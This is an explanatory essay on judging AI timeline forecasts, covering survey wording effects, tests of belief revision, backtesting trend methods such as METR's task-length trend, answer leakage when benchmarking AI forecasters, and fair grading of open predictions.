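| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Survey respondents put the date when machines can do every occupation 56 years later than the date when they can do every task. But if an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps people asked about "tasks" picture short, well-defined ones, while people asked about "occupations" think of surgeons and judges.

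The gap shows that a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" depends heavily on which question the journalist picked. Surveying more people would not help, because the problem is in the question. The gap doesn't show that any particular researcher is incoherent, because the two dates describe different groups. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

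Another inconsistency comes from how a survey asks for a date. Some respondents get fixed years ("How likely is this within 20 years?") and others get fixed probabilities ("In how many years will the chance reach 50%?"). Someone with a definite view could answer either question from the same beliefs. But *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that respondents given fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those given fixed years. At that rate, a forecast of 40 years with fixed years would be about 17 with fixed probabilities.

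*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a difference in the same direction in 2023. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports it in the 2016 survey and among online workers with no expertise in AI, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. AI Impacts does not know which wording gives more reliable answers. The published dates combine the two, which produces a figure somewhere between them, but there is no particular reason to think the correct answer is between them.

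People rarely contradict themselves when related questions are next to each other. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 310 people answered the forecasting questions, and only 12 gave probabilities that did not rise with time. The researchers excluded those 12. This is reasonable if the aim is a clean average, but it discards evidence about how carefully people answered. A tester who wants to find inconsistencies in human forecasts should probably ask the related questions on different days, or split them between random halves of a group.

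Before publishing a date, analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. These choices seem to affect the 50% date less than the question's wording does. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 survey with another method and got 2058 instead of 2061.

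Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer than relying on any single date. Since 2022, the dates in the table have moved earlier by 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations. Although researchers give different dates under the two wordings, both shifts could be responses to the same news. However, only about 10% of those invited replied to the latest survey, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to the survey paper.

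### When a group's intervals do not overlap

Comparing answers to differently worded survey questions reveals inconsistencies between groups. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, found a way to detect errors within one group answering the same question. He asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a 90% interval, a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. For example, he asked what percentage of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

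Most people gave narrow ranges in different places, although anyone could have been certain to be right by answering "between 0% and 100%". Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, noted that at most half of the narrow ranges could be right, whatever the result.

The check is to count how many intervals contain each possible answer and find the highest count. Suppose five people give the intervals 40–65, 50–70, 60–80, 85–95 and 90–99. Answers from 60 to 65 lie inside three of the intervals, and no answer lies inside more, so at least two people must be wrong.

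One such question doesn't quite prove overconfidence. Calibrated forecasters miss 10% of the time, and because they read the same news, many of them could miss on the same question. Shared misses cannot explain the same pattern across many questions, because the group's overall hit rate cannot exceed the average of the highest rates possible on each question. If that average is 50%, the group cannot be right 90% of the time. Carlini reports that the overconfidence appeared consistently across all his questions.

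The same idea works for probabilities. If half of a group gives an event 90% and the other half gives it 10%, their average Brier score will be (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41 whether or not the event happens. If they had all said 50%, they would have scored 0.25.

Neither calculation shows who is wrong. Someone who gave a wide interval may be well calibrated, and so may a few of those who gave narrow ones. Agreement shows even less, since people whose intervals all overlap could have made the same mistake. The check is most useful to someone about to rely on a confident expert. If equally confident experts give ranges that don't overlap, that person would be wise to use a wider range than any of them gave.

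### Testing revisions

Forecasters who revise their probabilities can also be inconsistent over time. If a forecaster's current probability reflects everything they know, they cannot expect the next revision to raise or lower it on average. If they expected a rise, they should have raised the probability already.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a single revision from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

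(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up much more certain.

For example, before two tosses of a fair coin, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

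- Half the time the first coin lands tails, and the probability falls to 0% and stays there. The movement is 0.25² = 0.0625.
- Half the time it lands heads, so the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125.

The average movement is 0.1875, exactly the initial uncertainty, but no single pair of tosses gives that figure. A perfectly rational observer's forecast always moves either a third as much as expected or two thirds more than expected.

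Suppose someone's probability that an AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 goes from 30% to 50%, 35%, 60% and 40%, and the milestone then fails to arrive. The total movement is 0.325, against an initial uncertainty of 0.21. This excess doesn't establish overreaction, because it is proportionally smaller than that of the coin-watcher whose first toss was heads. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the simplest version of the test needs a movement above 5 to reject rationality with 95% confidence, equivalent to more than twenty swings of 50 points. Augenblick and Rabin reduce the threshold to 2.69 with a tighter proof, but that is still very large, and a single forecast that hardly moves can never fail the test.

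The test therefore needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the usual statistical version only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would typically take a dozen or more resolved questions. They applied it to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others, so over-revising seems to be a lasting habit. Prices on a large sports-betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations. Testing AI forecasts this way would take more questions than usual, because AI questions are so correlated.

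### Does the steady shortening of AGI timelines show a mistake?

Published AGI dates have mostly moved earlier, which may suggest that forecasters update their forecasts too slowly. The surveyed date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had shortened slightly again.

The movement test cannot show whether this is irrational, because it needs probabilities, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, and most people publish dates. A five-year change is large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year, but small for someone whose uncertainty spanned decades. For dates, the equivalent rule is that the expected squared movement must equal the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster's expected date moves from 2047 to 2042, the squared movement is 25. With an initial standard deviation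 of 20 years, the variance would have to fall from 400 to 375 to match it, which is a standard deviation of 19.4 years. Readers cannot check this when forecasters publish only a date. Forecasters could fix the problem by also publishing, at every update, their probability that AGI will arrive by a particular year.

Even with probabilities, the test is poor at detecting steady drift. A probability that climbs from 20% to 50% in ten-point steps shows too much movement, because the uncertainty has risen. If it then climbs from 50% to 80% in the same way, that second stretch shows too little. Augenblick and Rabin say that detecting drift towards one outcome requires a completely different test.

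An alternative is to count the revisions in each direction. The four AI Impacts surveys give three revisions, all towards earlier dates. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, this would happen one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a mistake. The evidence is slightly stronger than that, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest possible dates, which by itself should push the average later. But each survey asked a different set of people.

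Timelines have also shortened less steadily than headlines suggest. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 researchers who had answered in 2016, and their collective forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. Kokotajlo's forecast also moved later in 2025 before moving earlier in 2026. The forecasters' own dated statements are a better source for counting revisions than press accounts, which can be unreliable. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project says that several articles about these changes contained substantial errors.

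Forecasters may still have been too slow to revise their forecasts. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who underreacts to strong evidence will keep revising in the same direction as they absorb the rest of it. This would fit Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated recent progress. However, a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern, and published dates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

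A reader can learn more by asking forecasters whether they expect to predict an earlier date in their next update. A forecaster who expects the date to move a year earlier on average should move it a year earlier now.

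## Testing a forecasting method on past data

When a forecasting method is explicit enough for other people to run, they can test it without waiting for the future. They apply it to the past, using only what people knew at the time, and see how well it would have done. This kind of test is a backtest, and it usually goes as follows:

1. Choose a past date, such as the end of 2019.
2. Hide everything that people learned after that date.
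3. Fit the method to the remaining data.
4. Forecast what happened next, at several horizons.
5. Score the forecasts against the outcomes, and score a baseline in the same way.
6. Move the date forward and repeat.

The tester then averages the errors separately for each horizon, since a method that works well one year ahead may be useless five years ahead.

A close fit to the whole record doesn't show that a method forecasts well, because a flexible enough formula can fit any record, including its random noise. Suppose someone measures an AI capability once a year for five years and finds that it has doubled 0, 1.2, 1.8, 3.1 and 3.9 times since the first measurement. A straight line misses every point slightly and predicts 4.9 doublings by the sixth year. A fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five points exactly but predicts only 0.5 doublings, which would mean the capability falls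 from 15 times its original level to 1.4 times its original level within a year.

Leaving the fifth point out of the fit would have revealed the problem. A straight line fitted to the first four points predicts 4.0 doublings for the fifth year, which is nearly right, while a curve through all four predicts 6.4.

### Technology costs as a model

The costs of older technologies have much longer records than AI benchmarks, so they are a good place to see what backtesting can do. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They tested six formulas, of which two are well known:

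- Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- Wright's law is that cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles.

Each formula was fitted to the data before a given year and used to forecast the later years, and this was repeated for every possible starting year. Errors were measured in logarithms, so predicting twice the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it.

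Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. For the other formulas, the error grew with the horizon roughly as

√error = a + b × horizon,

where b was typically about 0.025 per year. From data up to 2009, for example, they used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error that gave a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

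Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. This is a problem for AI forecasters, because a new technology has no long record to show whether it is predictable.

Nagy and colleagues' test also gave Wright's law information that a real forecaster would lack. It measured how well the law predicted cost at a given level of production, using the actual later production figures. Someone forecasting the cost in 2030 would have to forecast production too. Similarly, any method that predicts AI performance from the computing power used in training requires a forecast of that computing power. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage over Moore's law in later backtests. The two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between their forecasts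 is little extra evidence.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly errors should grow. They start each forecast from the latest cost and treat yearly changes as a steady drift plus random noise. If someone estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error, as a multiple of the estimated variance of a year's noise, is

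(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term reflects random shocks, which accumulate over time. Because the forecaster's estimate of the slope is slightly wrong, the forecast also drifts further off with each year of extrapolation, which adds the τ²/m term. When the forecaster estimates the slope from five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 at one year, 20 at five years and 60 at ten.

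Farmer and Lafond pooled the records of 53 technologies to make 8,212 forecasts, though forecasts from the same record overlap and are far from independent. They had started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they chose which to remove using the full records, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. A backtest of AI trends has a similar weakness if the tester picks benchmarks that are famous because their scores rose smoothly.

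Trend methods have a decent record on other technologies. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014 and forecast counts to 2018. All the later counts fell within the forecast ranges. In another study, of six energy technologies, both the experts and the trend formulas predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

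### METR's trend in task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced what is probably the best-known trend in AI forecasting. These METR researchers timed skilled people on software tasks that took from one second to many hours, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

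where t is the time a person needs for the task. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h summarises the model's ability as a length of task. METR calls h a "time horizon", but it is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast.

Between 2019 and early 2025, h doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a check, Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend to models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This supports the idea that the pace was steady, but a forecaster needs to predict later data from earlier data, and this check does the reverse.

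Later models allow a test in the right direction. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has an h of 121 minutes in METR's revised figures. Over the next ten months, doubling every seven months would have raised this to about 5.4 hours, and doubling every four months to about 11.4 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Timothy Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). This is closer to the faster trend's prediction, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was.

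A fair backtest also has to use the data as they stood at the time. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and recalculated its results. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the mix of tasks had changed somewhat. Backtesting a forecast from March 2025 with the new figures gives the method information that nobody had then.

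By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, fits the trend to older models and compares it with newer ones, but leaves out any model with a time horizon above 16 hours. Excluding unreliable measurements is reasonable, but it removes the models most likely to show that progress has sped up, which biases the comparison towards the slower trend.

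Even a perfect backtest of METR's trend would only show that the method predicts results on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that extrapolations of the trend badly overestimate what AI can do in messier real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although performance on more and less messy tasks improved at similar rates.

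### What happens when the slope changes

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. Over 18 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 6-fold (2^(18/7) = 5.9), while one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold (2^(18/4) = 22.6). Anyone who chose the wrong one of these trends in early 2025 would have been off by a factor of nearly four by autumn 2026.

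Both trends had good arguments behind them at the time. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Results on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified gave about 70 days, although this was probably too short because people had underestimated how long the easiest problems take. The researchers still used the longer record for their main forecast, because the faster trend depended on only seven leading models. They expected that by about mid-2029 AI would handle software tasks that take a person a month, while the faster trend implied around 2027.

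Farmer and Lafond's model helps to explain why this was a difficult choice. If K is the standard deviation of a year's noise, a slope estimated from m years of data has a variance of K²/m. Suppose K is one doubling:

- One year of data gives a variance of 1.
- Five years of data give a variance of 0.2, which is much better if the pace has stayed the same.
- The two trends differ by 12/4 − 12/7 = 1.29 doublings a year. If the pace has really changed by that much, the five-year estimate has an expected squared error of about 1.29² + 0.2, or nearly 1.9.

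On these numbers, the shorter record is the better choice if a forecaster thinks there is at least about a 48% chance that the change is real. At even odds, averaging the two slopes gives an expected squared error of about 0.6, against about 1 for either slope alone. Todd's habit of putting his forecasts halfway between the trends was therefore sensible given what he knew, even though they turned out too low.

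In METR's revised figures, the doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days, so progress was faster than the fast trend people had been debating. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that within about a month of making her forecasts for 2026, she thought those for software engineering were much too conservative.

The trend may since have broken again. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it is very unsure of that number. It also warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. According to Zvi's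 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Backtesting is little help in deciding whether to trust the new pace. Comparing a rule such as "always use the long-run trend" with "switch to the recent trend" requires a record with many breaks in the trend, and AI has had perhaps two. Farmer and Lafond's cost data contain several, and their forecast errors include the effect of those breaks, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. But AI now seems to speed up its own development, unlike products in the data such as beer and solar panels, so the data may understate how often AI trends will change.

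### Forecasting benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Some predicted a score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer), and used that to predict the benchmark score. The researchers used data from older models to forecast the results of newer ones, then added the newer models to the data and repeated the process.

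They then used one of the two-step methods to forecast results for the beginning of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 87% for the best AI agents and 54% for agents whose developers had put little effort into getting the most out of the model. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. That was only slightly better than the "no change" baseline, o3's 71.7% from December 2024, which was about nine points too low. The 54% forecast is harder to grade because the result depends on how much effort counts as "little".

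The backtest covered 38 models on a leaderboard of ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. It did not test the last step, predicting a model's success as an agent from its general ability, even though the 2026 forecasts depended most on that step. Further tests on this benchmark will not help much, because scores are approaching the maximum. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers are moving to a harder set of problems for this reason.

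### AI forecasters and questions from the past

Backtesting also works for AI systems that make forecasts. The method being tested is a language model with its instructions and tools, and the past data are questions that have already resolved.

*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes one such test, Bench to the Future 3, which the company built to improve its own system. The test has 1,907 resolved questions, 1,515 with yes-or-no answers and 392 with numerical ones. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the answer was known. The AI forecaster gets a simulated date, searches the saved pages and gives a probability or a range of probabilities. The search tool never returns a page from after the simulated date.

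A full run takes hours and costs about $2,000, whereas a live tournament takes months and produces a few hundred results. FutureSearch can also change one part of its system and rerun exactly the same questions. It then compares the two versions question by question, which removes most of the noise from some questions being harder than others. By this method, FutureSearch's system beat the best single model in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. (The score combines Brier scores with a similar score for numerical questions.)

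The people who run these fast tests don't check every answer by hand, so some answers can be wrong. Bosse and colleagues, who built the automated system behind an earlier set of questions, checked 100 resolutions and found four errors, including two wrong yes-or-no answers. Even this low error rate matters when the differences between forecasters are so small. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 99% to a group of events that all happen and another gives 90%. The first has a Brier score lower by 0.0099. If 2% of the answers are wrong, that lead falls to 0.0063, because the more confident forecaster loses more on each wrong answer.

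The questions in the previous edition, Bench to the Future 2, were mostly about government policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases, and all resolved within about three months, so doing well on them is not direct evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress two years ahead. Even one extra month can matter. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 with two different sets of software, the two setups did equally well 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.145.

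### How the answers leak

Someone backtesting a trend line can delete the later data, but it is much harder to remove what a language model has already learned from such data. Information about the outcomes can also leak into the test in other ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that leakage, along with other flaws, makes many claims of human-level AI forecasting hard to trust.

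The most obvious problem with testing a model on past events is that it may have learned about them during training, so that it remembers the outcomes instead of forecasting them. The training cutoff date that its developer gives may not be exact. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on Bench to the Future 2, whose questions date from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions were written. Sets of past questions therefore go out of date as new models appear.

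Search engines can also reveal information from after the forecast date. A page may keep its original date after someone has updated it, and a search engine may rank an old page highly because of something that happened later. Saving the pages in advance, as FutureSearch does, prevents most of these problems.

Some leaks come from how the tester chooses questions. Suppose in 2026 a tester collects only questions with known answers, and one is whether people will land on Mars before 2040. The answer has to be yes, because nobody could know until 2040 that it was no. A forecaster who noticed how the tester chose the questions could get this right without knowing anything about space travel. Bosse and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their questions before the outcomes and setting all the deadlines within the same few months.

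Even a small leak of answers is enough to spoil a comparison. If the answers to a fraction λ of the questions have leaked to a model, and it forecasts those questions perfectly, its measured Brier score falls from B to (1 − λ)B. The best basic agent on Bench to the Future 2 scored 0.131. A 3% leak would lower this by about 0.004, which Liptay and colleagues give as the smallest difference the test can detect. A 9% leak would lower it by 0.012, as much as the gap between the two best agents.

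Developers can also overfit a backtest without leakage. If they try many versions of a system on the same questions and keep the best, some of its advantage will be luck. FutureSearch acknowledges this and treats live tournaments as the real test. It reports that its system ranked first among 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026, and that rankings on past questions track rankings on live ones. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a company that sells a forecaster.

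### Live testing on ForecastBench

Asking questions whose answers nobody knows yet avoids leakage. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives AI systems new questions and scores their forecasts as events happen. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are about data series such as share prices and interest rates.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

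High p-values show that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal. In a later analysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, Cassi's Brier score on the market questions was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters' after an adjustment for difficulty. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this difference, so the data are consistent with anything from a superforecaster lead of about 0.02 to a Cassi lead of about 0.03. FutureSearch considers even 0.01 a substantial gap.

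The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems have answered different, newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. It listed this as a caveat in its announcement and said the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised stronger objections. It pointed out that the people in the 2024 test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and experiments have found that teams do better. The institute had planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment argued in advance that repeating the same design would only make the human forecasts more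 recent. The company makes a fair point about what the result means, since ForecastBench compares AI systems with what individual superforecasters did in 2024, not with the best a team of them could do now.

Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were really forecasting. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* had warned about this kind of borrowing from human forecasts. A system that mostly copies prices would be of little use on a question without a market.

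Dominus tried to measure how much the forecasters improve on the price. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50, and higher scores are better. The institute's own basic models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6.

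Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This slightly overstates the result, because the statistical test used the price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because competing systems can look up current information. Copying the older price would have given a Brier score 0.0076 worse, so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they were shown.

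Taken separately, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat even the newer price. Dominus argues that neither result needs a correction for the 527 comparisons, since other people had singled out both beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already doing well on many of the same questions.

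A cleaner test would have people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus has done this in several tournaments. FutureSearch acknowledges that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat every bot in the earlier seasons, including FutureSearch's own.

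## Grading past forecasts, including those still open

A backtest only tests a method. Grading the forecasts that people published at the time also tests the judgment they added, and nothing can leak, because nobody knew the answers yet. A fair grader would take these steps:

1. Collect every forecast that the person or group made, not only the famous ones.
2. Fix the grading rules before looking at the outcomes, including what counts as partly right.
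3. Have someone other than the forecaster do the grading.
4. Score a baseline on the same questions.
5. List the forecasts that nobody can grade yet, and those too vague to grade at all.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site calls "the loudest public predictions". By 4 September, five of its eleven forecasts had settled. Only one of the five had come true, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include a forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Forecasts like that often become famous because they are extreme, so a hit rate of one in five is little evidence of how accurate ordinary forecasters are.

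Even a large collection of public statements can be biased. AI Impacts (2015) compared seven surveys about human-level AI with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the overall difference was around a decade. People with surprising views are probably more eager to publish them.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests hiding the predictor's name when judging a non-expert's prediction. If that is impossible, the judge can ask whether the prediction would seem as convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett.

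Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps to separate the forecasters' skill from the ease of the questions. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) describes a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) if it has happened k times in n tries. The forecasts beat this rule by 1.25 points across all 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 points across the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may choose harder questions about it.

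*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also specifies what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

### Questions that can only close early as "yes"

Suppose a question asks whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030. If AI reaches it in 2026, the question can close as "yes" that year, but it cannot close as "no" until 2030 is over. If someone grades only the closed ones among such questions in 2026, every answer will be "yes", and the forecaster who gave the highest probabilities will score best.

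Suppose Ann gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and Ben gives each 30%. By the end of 2026, three have happened. On those three, Ann's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben's is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, so Ann seems to be a far better forecaster. If she had given every milestone 100%, her score would have been even better, at 0.

To use all ten questions, the grader needs to know what chance each of them gave the milestones of arriving by the end of 2026. Suppose Ann's forecasts implied 60% and Ben's 10%. For the period up to then, all ten questions have answers, three "yes" and seven "no":

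- Ann: (3 × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.30
- Ben: (3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.25

Now Ben is ahead. He isn't impressive, though, since answering 50% to every question would also have scored 0.25.

Ben's lead is provisional, because the 2026 grade tests how fast each of them expected the milestones to arrive, not their forecasts for 2030. If at least six of the ten milestones arrive by the end of 2030, Ann will have the better score on the original questions. Metaculus leaves such questions out until their planned date. Waiting tests the original forecasts without this bias, but here it would take another four years.

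The same bias applies to real surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in 2023 gave several milestones, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. A grader can record successes as they happen, but those successes are not a fair sample of the full list.

### Reading a chance off a range of dates

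The easiest way to get the missing probabilities is to ask for them when people make their forecasts. A full distribution over dates gives the chance that something will have happened by any given date. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published such distributions for an "Automated Coder", their name for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Three dates summarise each one:

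| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Halstead's forecasts both imply a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive by the start of 2027, and Lifland's implies a lower chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, all three will have Brier scores of about 0.01 or less. The scores will hardly distinguish the forecasts, even though the dates by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving are up to 26 months apart.

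November 2027 would be a much better test. Kokotajlo's implied chance is 50%. Halstead's has to be estimated from the dates on either side. November is 10 months into the 24 between his 10% and 50% dates, so a straight line gives 10 + 40 × 10/24, or about 27%. The same method gives Lifland about 16%. (A real grader should use the full published curves, which aren't straight.)

| | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
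|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the milestone has arrived | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Brier score if it hasn't | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them impossible to grade. The forecasters changed their minds in November 2026. A grader should keep the August forecasts under their original date and grade the newer ones separately. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their records by revising at the last minute.

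When a forecaster has published only one probability, the grader has to guess the rest of the distribution, and the guess can decide who wins. Suppose Ann and Ben made their forecasts at the start of 2025, and the grader assumes that each milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived yet. Two of the six years have passed, so the implied chances are:

- Ann: 1 − 0.2^(2/6) = 42%
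- Ben: 1 − 0.7^(2/6) = 11%

Their scores on the ten milestones are then 0.22 and 0.25, and Ann is ahead again. To avoid this, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities (as Adamczewski describes), which leaves analysts much less room to influence the result.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's date if the prediction came from a group.

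Of the 95 predictions, 15 had already failed and none had succeeded. None could have succeeded yet, because human-level AI had not arrived. The only predictions anyone could grade were those whose dates had passed, and these were all wrong. The 15 failures are good evidence against the people who made those predictions, but they don't show that the other 80 predictions were wrong too.

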